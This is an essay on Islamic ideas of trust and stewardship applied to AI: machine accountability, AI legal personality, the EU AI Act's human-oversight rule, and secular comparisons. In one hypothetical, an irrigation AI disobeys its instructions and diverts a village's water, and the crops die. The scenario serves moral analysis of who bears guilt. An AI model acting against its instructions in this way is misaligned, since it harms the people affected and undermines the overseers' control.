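The jinn are the clearest proof that an accountable being need not be human. In chapter 72 of the Quran, a group of them hear the Quran recited and believe in it. They report that some jinn have submitted to God while others have gone astray and will be fuel for hell (72:14–15). In 6:130, God asks jinn and humans together whether messengers came to them. When al-Attar writes that moral agency belongs to humans, she is comparing them with animals and robots, and presumably does not have the jinn in mind.

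The case of the jinn also shows that being a mukallaf may not be the same as sharing the human trust. Most commentators identify the trust in 33:72 with religious duties. If they are right, the jinn must carry something very similar even though the verse mentions only the human being, so the fact that it doesn't mention machines would not exclude them either. But if the trust is unique to humanity, a machine might become accountable, as the jinn are, and still have no share in it.

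However, Muslims believe that the jinn are accountable because God says so. Even if a machine passed every test of moral reasoning that people could devise, a Muslim would still lack that kind of evidence for the machine's accountability.

### Could God replace humanity?

In 47:38, God warns believers who are reluctant to spend in his cause that if they turn away, he will replace them with another people who will not be like them. When asked who these people were, the Prophet pointed to Salman the Persian and his people, according to a hadith in al-Tirmidhi's collection. On that reading, the replacements are human. In 14:19, God says he could remove his audience and bring "a new creation", which sounds broader but may also mean only other people.

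Two more verses use the root of the word khalifah. In 6:133, God could remove people and have "whatever He wills" succeed them. Arabic speakers normally use the pronoun translated as "whatever" for things, not persons, although God then compares this with raising his audience from the offspring of another people. In 43:60, he says that he could have put angels on earth as successors, which is the best evidence that succession is not limited to humans.

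The story that Adam replaced the jinn also suggests that humanity could be replaced, since it would mean that one kind of creature has already succeeded another. But God says only that he could replace humanity, never that he will, and no verse suggests that people would build the replacement.

### Why engineers cannot make the appointment

All these possibilities depend on God. He created the jinn and sent them messengers, the replacement verses are about what he could do if he willed, and in 2:30 he places the khalifah on earth himself. A critic can therefore argue that no company can confer the role, however capable its machine is.

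This is a good reply to any engineer who claims to be building the next khalifah, but it does not show that God would never make a machine accountable. Parents don't confer taklif on their children either. They raise a child, who comes under God's commands on reaching maturity without needing a separate revelation. A Muslim who believes that God creates everything, including what people make, could suppose that a machine might become accountable in a similar way.

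Unlike a machine, a child belongs to a species that God has already addressed. Muslims generally hold that prophethood ended with Muhammad, whom the Quran calls the seal of the prophets (33:40), so they cannot expect a new prophet to announce that machines are now mukallafs. If a machine did become accountable, people might never find out. This would be less of a problem for the Mu'tazila, who thought reason alone creates some duties. On their view, a machine that really understood why lying is wrong would already have a duty not to lie, though they would still have to establish that it understood.

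### A cup for consciousness

In *Islamic Classical Theism and the Prospect of Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Istanbul philosopher Enis Doko argued that Muslims who accept classical theism should be open to the possibility of strong AI, meaning AI with genuine mental states, whether or not they believe in an immaterial soul. Classical theism attributes minds to both God and creatures, so minds do not seem to require a particular kind of stuff.

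Doko (2026), in *From Combination to Individuation*, makes a more demanding case, drawing on two earlier thinkers. Ibn al-Arabi (d. 1240), an Andalusian mystic, saw every creature as a place where some of God's names become manifest. Mulla Sadra, a seventeenth-century Iranian philosopher, held that existence comes in degrees. On Doko's reading, awareness comes in degrees along with existence, so even silicon has some awareness, and a mind could arise from it without a miracle. He admits that neither thinker discussed machines and that many theologians would reject this worldview.

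Doko thinks the difficult part is gathering awareness into one lasting point of view. He looks for close causal integration, presence to oneself, a boundary between self and world, continuity over time and the ability to maintain oneself. He thinks present chatbots probably lack these features and may be "zombie-like", behaving intelligently without conscious experience. This claim is about current designs. Having all these features would not prove that a system was conscious, but it would make the system a more serious candidate.

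Doko answers the charge of playing God by saying that engineers shape the "cup", while God supplies any consciousness that fills it. This fits well with the point that people cannot confer taklif. But he does not think a conscious machine would be "a khalīfah in the full human sense", because it would reflect only some of God's names, whereas human beings can reflect them comprehensively. He asserts this limit more than he argues for it, and if existence comes in degrees, one may ask why no machine could ever reach the human degree. He also leaves open whether such a machine would be a mukallaf or only a being whom people could wrong, as they can wrong a horse.

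### If the machine is better at the job

A superintelligence would exceed humans in intelligence and power, which threatens any account that distinguishes humans by those qualities. *Answering Divine Love* (2023), an article in the philosophy journal *Sophia*, applies this argument to premodern Sunni commentary on the angels' objection to Adam. The commentators distinguished humans by stewardship and by a kind of knowledge, presumably like Adam's when he repeated the names. The article calls both marks "brittle" and predicts they will disappear once such a machine exists. A machine could recite more names than Adam, and it might manage a river better than any human steward.

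*Answering Divine Love* draws instead on Ibn al-Arabi, who often quoted a saying, disputed by hadith critics, that God was a hidden treasure who loved to be known and so created the world. The article argues that humans are special because of how fully they can respond to that love, by imitating divine virtues that work in illogical ways and by showing fragility and lack. Forgiving the debt of someone who will probably borrow again might be an example of such a virtue. A superintelligence would already respond in part, but it would have to develop these traits before it could respond as humans do.

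This idea is attractive because it doesn't require people to outperform machines, but it may not be much stronger than stewardship. If a machine only has to make progress towards these traits, it could in principle catch up. A machine that depends on a power cable is fragile in one sense, and more work is needed to explain why that fragility does not count.

Al-Razi offers a simpler answer to the worry about stewardship. In his last major theological work, he argued that angels are superior to human beings because they worship without tiring, know without error and have no bodies to feed. He did not think that human hardship in worship makes up the difference. A baker works hard for his bread while a ruler gets his without effort, but nobody ranks the baker higher for that. Al-Razi also pointed out that in 17:70 God prefers humans to "much" of his creation, not all of it, and that Adam was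 khalifah only on earth.

Most theologians of al-Razi's own Ash'ari school ranked prophets and righteous people above the angels. He had agreed in an earlier book but later ranked the angels higher. If that later view is right, God made Adam khalifah even though better creatures were available. Superior ability would then neither entitle a machine to the role nor release humans from it, just as goods a merchant leaves with one neighbour remain that neighbour's responsibility even if a cleverer one lives across the street.

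A superintelligence would resemble al-Razi's angels only in part. Like them, it would not get tired, but it would have a very large body, made up of data centres, and it could still make mistakes. Al-Razi valued the angels' constant worship most, and a machine could be brilliant without worshipping anything.

### A person in law

In its 2025 resolution, the International Islamic Fiqh Academy recommended a legal study of whether AI should have any form of legal personality, as Calm Faith's *What Islamic Authorities Have Ruled About Artificial Intelligence* reports. A legal person can own property, owe debts and appear in court. Companies are legal persons, but nobody thinks they have religious duties or will face God's judgment. Islamic law already lets a newborn baby inherit, years before taklif begins. The study could therefore recommend some form of personality without implying that a machine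 is a mukallaf, let alone a khalifah.

The question matters in practice because software already makes deals. *A Shariah Analysis on Artificial Intelligence and Its Adoption*, a Malaysian study of Islamic finance, cites automated trading systems that carry out sales with no human involved, which raises doubts about legal capacity and intention. Farajpour, Mahmoudi Moghadam and colleagues compare Iranian and European law in *The Legal Effects and Implications of Granting Legal Personality to Artificial Intelligence* and suggest a "limited legal personality", combined with clear rules on the liability of the producer, the operator and the supervising body.

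Those rules matter more than the title. Suppose a delivery company registers its AI agent as a legal person with a fund of $10,000, and the agent's mistake ruins a shipment of medicine worth $1 million. If the victims can claim only from the agent, the company has used the agent's legal personality to escape a debt. If they can also claim from the company, the fund may help them recover the first $10,000 sooner.

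### A machine that asks to bear the trust

Suppose a river authority uses a machine to share out irrigation water. The machine can explain 33:72 as well as any exegete, and it asks to bear the trust. Farmers can change its mind by showing it a mistake, and it remembers what they told it. One dry summer, against its instructions, it sends a village's water to a larger farm, and the village's crops die.

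| Position | What it implies about the machine |
|---|---|
| Abdin | It can change its behaviour but cannot repent, because it has no self to overcome |
| Al-Attar | It is not a moral agent, however advanced it is |
| Abd al-Jabbar's definition | It is a mukallaf if it is really alive, knowing and willing |
| Doko | It may be a conscious subject, but not a khalifah in the full human sense |
| *Answering Divine Love* | It responds to God's love in part, but not yet as humans can |
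| Al-Razi on angels | It may be a better creature than its operators without holding their office |
| Khalifah as successor | It lives alongside people, and succeeds them only if God puts it in their place |

The machine's request for the trust shows little about its fitness to hold it, because its developers could have trained it to ask for the trust or to decline it, as the mountains did. Eagerness is also a weak qualification, since the Qur'an describes the human being who took up the trust as "unjust and ignorant".

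The machine's response to correction is more interesting, but its significance depends on how the correction works. If the farmers give the machine reasons and it changes its mind, it is behaving like someone who can learn from a wrong, but if it shows remorse only after an engineer edits a file overnight, the engineer produced that remorse. People need to be able to edit or stop a machine whose character they cannot be sure of, so the safest design may also make it hardest to tell whether the machine has a conscience of its own.

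As long as the machine is not a mukallaf, only people can answer for the dead crops. If it were one, it would bear its own guilt, but the authority's staff would still bear theirs. In the hadith about shepherds, a master remains answerable for his household even though his servant answers too. The staff would have to explain why they gave the machine control of the sluices, whether they had seen it ignore instructions before, and why nobody noticed a whole village going dry.

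The machine's guilt would not reduce the staff's guilt for their own carelessness, but they would have less to answer for. If they had chosen the machine carefully, supervised it properly and given it clear orders, its disobedience might be entirely its own fault, as an adult employee's can be. If the machine were a mere tool, the staff could still call the loss an accident, but they could not blame the tool.

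The staff would also have duties towards the machine. If the authority came to believe that its machine was accountable to God, it could hardly keep treating the machine as equipment. Doko warns that building conscious beings to obey could be a new form of domination. Classical jurists regarded slaves as mukallafs and still let other people own them, but few Muslims today would want to revive that precedent for machines.

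Even if a machine replaced humanity, people would still answer to God after death. In 47:38, God replaces those who turn away from their duty, so being replaced can't excuse them from it. An engineer who deliberately built a machine to supplant humanity could not defend himself by citing God's power to bring a new creation, any more than an arsonist could cite God's power to destroy a town.

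## Does trusteeship add anything to ordinary accountability?

People who don't believe in God would also condemn an engineer who deliberately built a machine to supplant humanity. If they can reach that verdict without amanah or khilafah, what do the two ideas contribute? One way to find out is to replace either word with "responsibility" in a recommendation about AI and see what changes.

Swapping trusteeship for ordinary accountability might change what somebody ought to do, only their motive for doing it, or only the justification a writer gives for it. For example, two people may both return a lost wallet from different motives, one because he believes God is watching and the other because she feels sorry for the owner.

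### Three passages put to the test

AbuTaleb and colleagues write that AI's energy consumption "demands a rigorous ethic of stewardship (khilafa)". Their advice on saving resources would be the same if they had written "responsibility" instead, and a non-religious environmentalist could accept it. Appealing to khilafah also doesn't establish the missing threshold for waste.

Trusteeship adds slightly more in a passage about engineers. AbuTaleb and colleagues want them to see their work as khilafah because technical decisions have "spiritual and societal consequences". If "responsibility" replaced "khilafah", the reader would still have a reason to expect societal consequences, but not spiritual ones. An engineer who accepts the original wording has something at stake even in a decision that nobody will review. This changes her motive, but the passage doesn't call for her to decide differently.

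The third example is the abstract of *Reconstructing Artificial Intelligence Ethics through Qur'anic Values of Ihsan and Amanah*. It lists privacy, justice, transparency and accountability as concerns about AI, says that people often raise them without a firm basis in religious or moral values, and offers amanah and *ihsan* (excellence) as that basis. Many secular guidelines include the same four concerns, so the difference here is mostly in the justification.

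But the test can understate what amanah adds, because "responsibility" is a vague replacement. In the law of deposits, a keeper may not wear the clothes or ride the horse that someone has left with him. Someone told only to be responsible for the horse might decide that a short ride would be good for it. Amanah in this narrow sense means more than "responsibility". It may not mean much more than "trustee" or "bailee", the English legal terms for people who hold property for others, because they too generally may not use it for their own benefit.

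A paper can also reach distinctively Islamic decisions without relying on trusteeship. AbuTaleb and colleagues would refuse a machine that issues fatwas, although a consumer group might welcome one that was cheap and usually right. They mention khilafah, but their refusal doesn't depend on it. It rests partly on accountable authorship and partly on a classical list of what Islamic law protects: religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. They put religion first, so they rank accurate guidance above easy access to it.

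### The European rule on human oversight

The European Union's AI Act is a useful comparison because it makes human oversight a legal requirement. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
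- interpret its output, and stay alert to the habit of trusting it too readily
- ignore or reverse its output, or decide not to use it at all
- bring it to a halt in a safe state.

The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and the setting in which people use it, so the rule limits autonomy without banning it. For systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, two competent people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers may waive this second check for police and border officials.

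Article 14 of the EU AI Act is close to what the law of deposits seems to require of anyone who holds an AI system on trust, and it is more precise than most Muslim writing on oversight. A Muslim hospital director who wanted to treat an AI system as amanah could learn more about the practical arrangements from Article 14 than from Qur'an 33:72.

The rule does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Lawmakers said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation also lets the Commission limit Article 14 for some products if other European law protects people at least as well.

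Suppose a manager in Lyon buys software today that rejects job applicants, and she can't check its decisions. She can say that the AI Act's oversight rules won't apply for another year. That is no excuse if she holds her power over the applicants on trust, because the software may be treating them unfairly now. Trusteeship therefore requires more of her than the Act currently does. But any decent manager could reason the same way, whatever her religious beliefs.

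### Stewards in the Christian tradition

Christians have their own account of delegated authority. In Genesis, God makes human beings in his image and tells them to rule over other creatures. In *Beyond Anthropocentrism*, Stefanus and Ming (2026), writing from two Christian colleges in Indonesia, compare this with the idea of the khalifah. They argue that both religions treat human authority as borrowed and accountable rather than as ownership, and they use the word amanah for this shared idea. They also report that Christian scholars now read the Hebrew verbs for ruling and subduing as describing a shepherd's care, much as Muslim environmentalists reinterpreted the khalifah as a caretaker instead of a ruler.

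On 25 May 2026, Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical, or papal teaching letter, which is devoted to AI. In *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas*, Harcourt reports that the Pope wants clarity about who is liable when AI goes wrong, and thinks a more moral AI is not enough if only a few people determine its morality. Muslims who regard power as a trust could support both points as stated.

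The theology behind them differs more. *Technology and Theology, as Artificial Intelligence Comes of Age* (Amo Usanos and Farrugia, 2026) quotes Leo's view that innovation can be "a human form of participation in the divine act of creation". An Ash'ari theologian, who holds that God alone creates, would probably object to that. The image of God also describes what human beings are, whereas the trust in 33:72 is something they carry and may betray, and God calls them unjust and ignorant. That reproach is a good check on an executive's self-confidence, but the Christian doctrine of sin can provide a similar warning, so even here the practical difference is small.

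### Four candidates for distinct content

If trusteeship adds anything, it is most likely answerability to God, from which neither a parliament nor the people affected can release anyone. A company might design a companion chatbot to make lonely customers spend as much as possible. Even if the law allows this and every customer has accepted the terms, on this view the company still has to answer to God. Many secular critics would also call the product exploitative, so they would reach the same decision.

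The decisions differ when consent is fully informed and nobody else suffers. A wealthy man who enjoys losing small sums might ask for an AI poker partner that takes real bets. A developer who thinks informed consent settles the matter could build it, while a Muslim developer would refuse because the Quran forbids gambling (5:90). The refusal rests mainly on that prohibition. Answerability to God explains only why the customer's consent cannot remove it, since people can waive only what is owed to themselves. The owner of a lost ring, for example, can forgive the keeper who was careless with it.

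Possession without full ownership is a better candidate for what trusteeship adds. Suppose a founder owns the only copy of a model that predicts crop disease. His contracts with farmers have ended, and he deletes the model in a fit of temper. Someone with a strong view of property rights would say it was his to delete. If he held it on trust from God, he had no right to destroy a useful thing for no good reason. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, would also object, because the farmers could have used the model. But the idea of a trust also applies to cases that the utilitarian has little reason to care about, such as squandering surplus power nobody else could have used.

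Considering people's intentions seldom changes what they should do. Suppose two companies publish equally honest reports about a dangerous flaw, one to warn the public and the other to embarrass a rival. Readers get the same warning. According to a famous hadith, deeds are judged by intentions, so only the first company's staff can expect much credit from God. Despite its doubts about intention, *A Shariah Analysis on Artificial Intelligence and Its Adoption* concludes that AI is permissible as a supportive tool and that accountable people remain responsible for automated trades. Most secular lawyers would also hold those people responsible.

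Preaching may be an exception, where trusteeship adds something to ordinary accountability. AbuTaleb and colleagues object to a preacher passing off a sermon drafted by ChatGPT as his own scholarship, which ordinary honesty also forbids. If he told the congregation that a machine had written every word, he would no longer be dishonest, but a Muslim who expects a sermon to come from sincere effort might still want him to write it himself.

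The last candidate is the guilt that falls on a passive community when a collective obligation goes unfulfilled, which can change what a person decides to do. A statistician at an insurance company may have no connection with AI, and in much of the United States the law would not even require her to rescue a drowning stranger. But under the rules of collective obligation, if she is able to help test dangerous models, she has to find out whether enough people are already doing it. However, a jurist could teach these rules without mentioning Adam's appointment as khalifah or the offer of the trust to the mountains, because the rules do not depend on either.

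| Candidate | What it changes | Does it need the idea of a trust or a khalifah? |
|---|---|---|
| Answerability to God | Mainly the motive; a decision only when joined to a specific command | No, being under God's commands is enough |
| Possession without full ownership | Decisions about waste and destruction, even where nobody else loses | Yes, though God's ownership does much of the work |
| Attention to intention | The motive, and occasionally a decision about religious work | No |
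| Guilt of a passive community | Decisions by capable people who would otherwise stand by | No, it comes from the law of collective obligations |

Possession without full ownership is the only part of trusteeship that both changes decisions and depends on the idea of a trust. This result is narrower than one would expect from much of the writing on Islam and AI, but it is not trivial, because the people who control the most powerful models tend to defend their choices by saying that they own the models.

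### A mandate to build and a mandate to hold back

Critics can also object that the two ideas support opposite policies. In Quran 11:61, the prophet Salih tells the people of Thamud that God brought them forth from the earth and settled them in it. The Arabic verb for "settled" can also mean that he had them build it up or cultivate it, and many modern writers derive from it a duty to make the earth prosper. A minister could cite this verse in support of a new data centre that a campaigner opposes on the grounds of khilafah. Tlili's question about what a steward is supposed to do has no agreed answer here either.

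AbuTaleb and colleagues ask Muslims to limit AI's ecological harm. They also want Muslim-majority societies to build their own regional cloud networks, computing clusters and models, so as not to depend on a few mostly American companies. The two aims are compatible in principle, but a dry country may not have enough water to pursue both.

Writers who agree that people are accountable also disagree about whether to embrace AI at all. One writer on Amaliah, a British website for Muslim women, argues that people still make choices and will answer for them, and dismisses the claim that AI is inevitable as a sales pitch. Abdullah (2026) likewise leaves responsibility with the human conscience, but thinks discouraging people from engaging with AI confuses "protection with paralysis". AbuTaleb and colleagues say the question is how to engage with AI, not whether to.

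Defenders can reply that both sides of most political arguments also appeal to justice and freedom, and nobody concludes that those principles are empty. Even an elastic principle rules out some reasons. Under trusteeship, neither the minister nor the campaigner may argue that the valley is theirs to use as they please. In the same speech, Salih also tells Thamud to let a she-camel graze on God's earth and not to harm her (11:64), and they are destroyed after they hamstring her. A minister who quotes 11:61 should consider that limit too, although it will not help him decide how many megawatts are acceptable.

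A trustee needs further rules to weigh harms against benefits. AbuTaleb and colleagues offer several, including that preventing harm comes before gaining benefits and that a problem affecting a whole community comes before one affecting individuals. They also ask how severe the consequences are and whether there is an alternative without AI. These rules don't settle their own example of facial recognition. Police say it helps them find missing children, but it also enables the kind of mass surveillance that China has used against the Uyghurs. AbuTaleb and colleagues leave it to scholars to decide whether banning or permitting it would do less harm. The answer presumably depends on how honest a country's police are and whether its courts can restrain them.

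Trusteeship needs more specific rules to decide a case, as all general principles do. But if those rules decide the case, they explain the result more than trusteeship does. A Muslim jurist weighing the children's interests against the surveillance would reason the same way whether he thought khalifah meant "deputy" or "successor".

### People who reject the theology

Someone who doesn't believe in God has no reason to accept a duty to him. Harcourt, an Oxford philosopher, answers a similar objection to the Pope's argument. He thinks people can accept the special dignity of human beings without accepting that God made them in his image. In his view, people already recognize this dignity in how they treat one another, for instance by giving each other names instead of numbers and handling the dead with solemnity. He thinks this sense of human specialness comes first, and that religions and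 ethical theories are different attempts to understand it.

Many duties of trusteeship could similarly be justified on secular grounds. A secular engineer can agree that she should not release a model she can't control, because she cares about the people it might hurt. This makes cooperation easier, but it weakens the claim that trusteeship is indispensable, because conclusions that outsiders can easily reach by other routes depend less on amanah.

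Harcourt's approach also works less well for duties that do depend on God. It gives no reason to avoid wasting power that nobody needs, or to care whether a preacher's sermon is sincere. *Faith meets code* (2026), a University of Oxford commentary on theology and AI, argues that common ground between religious and secular thought "must be found rather than assumed", and that forcing a bland uniformity on people is likely to fail. A Muslim legislator who proposes independent audits can therefore defend them to colleagues by pointing to the harms they prevent, and keep the Day of Judgment as her own reason for voting. If she proposed a ban on computing that wastes surplus power but harms nobody, she would find it harder to offer a reason her colleagues share.

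### Does expecting judgment make people more responsible?

Trusteeship could still be valuable if it made people do what they already know they should. Rehman and Khalid rely on this kind of claim when they argue that external rules for AI cannot replace conscience. Stefanus and Ming write that spiritual awareness increases participation in restoring ecosystems, but they cite other researchers for this claim, and their own study compares texts.

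Experiments on whether religious reminders make people more generous have had mixed results. In 2007 the psychologists Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan asked people in Vancouver to unscramble sentences and then divide $10 between themselves and an anonymous stranger. In their second experiment, people whose sentences contained words such as "God" and "prophet" gave away $4.56 on average, compared with $2.56 for people who saw neutral words. A third group, who saw words related to secular justice such as "jury", "police" and "contract", gave $4.44. In 2015 Carlos Gomes and Michael McCullough repeated the comparison between religious and neutral words with 455 people and found no significant effect.

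In one of two field experiments with Muslims, reported in 2015, Erik Duhaime had 69 shopkeepers in Marrakesh choose how to split money between themselves and a charity. All those who chose while the call to prayer was sounding took the most generous option, compared with about six in ten at other times. The difference is striking, but the sample was small. The shopkeepers hear the call five times a day, so its effect must fade fairly quickly.

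The other experiment is closer to amanah, because it concerned money that people owed. In a study published in 2019, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues worked with an Islamic bank in Indonesia, which texted credit-card customers a saying of the Prophet that it is unjust for someone who can repay a debt not to do so. The share of customers who fell behind was 66% without the message and 4.4 percentage points lower with it, so the message changed the behaviour of roughly one in fifteen of those who would otherwise have paid late. The researchers also tried other messages and concluded that neither a simple reminder nor the mere mention of religion could explain the effect, so the moral claim itself seems to have mattered.

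None of these experiments involved people who build AI, and none tested a message about stewardship. They measured the effect of a brief reminder, not of a lifelong belief in judgment. A late card payment is also fairly private, whereas an engineer who wants to delay a launch has to persuade colleagues and may lose a bonus. The results give some reason to hope that moral appeals can influence Muslim engineers, but they don't show that appeals to God work better than appeals to professional duty.

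An association of Muslim engineers could test whether trusteeship adds anything to ordinary accountability. Before its members reviewed an AI system for safety, it could randomly give half of them a page about amanah and the other half an equally long page about professional responsibility. It could then count how many planted faults each group reported.
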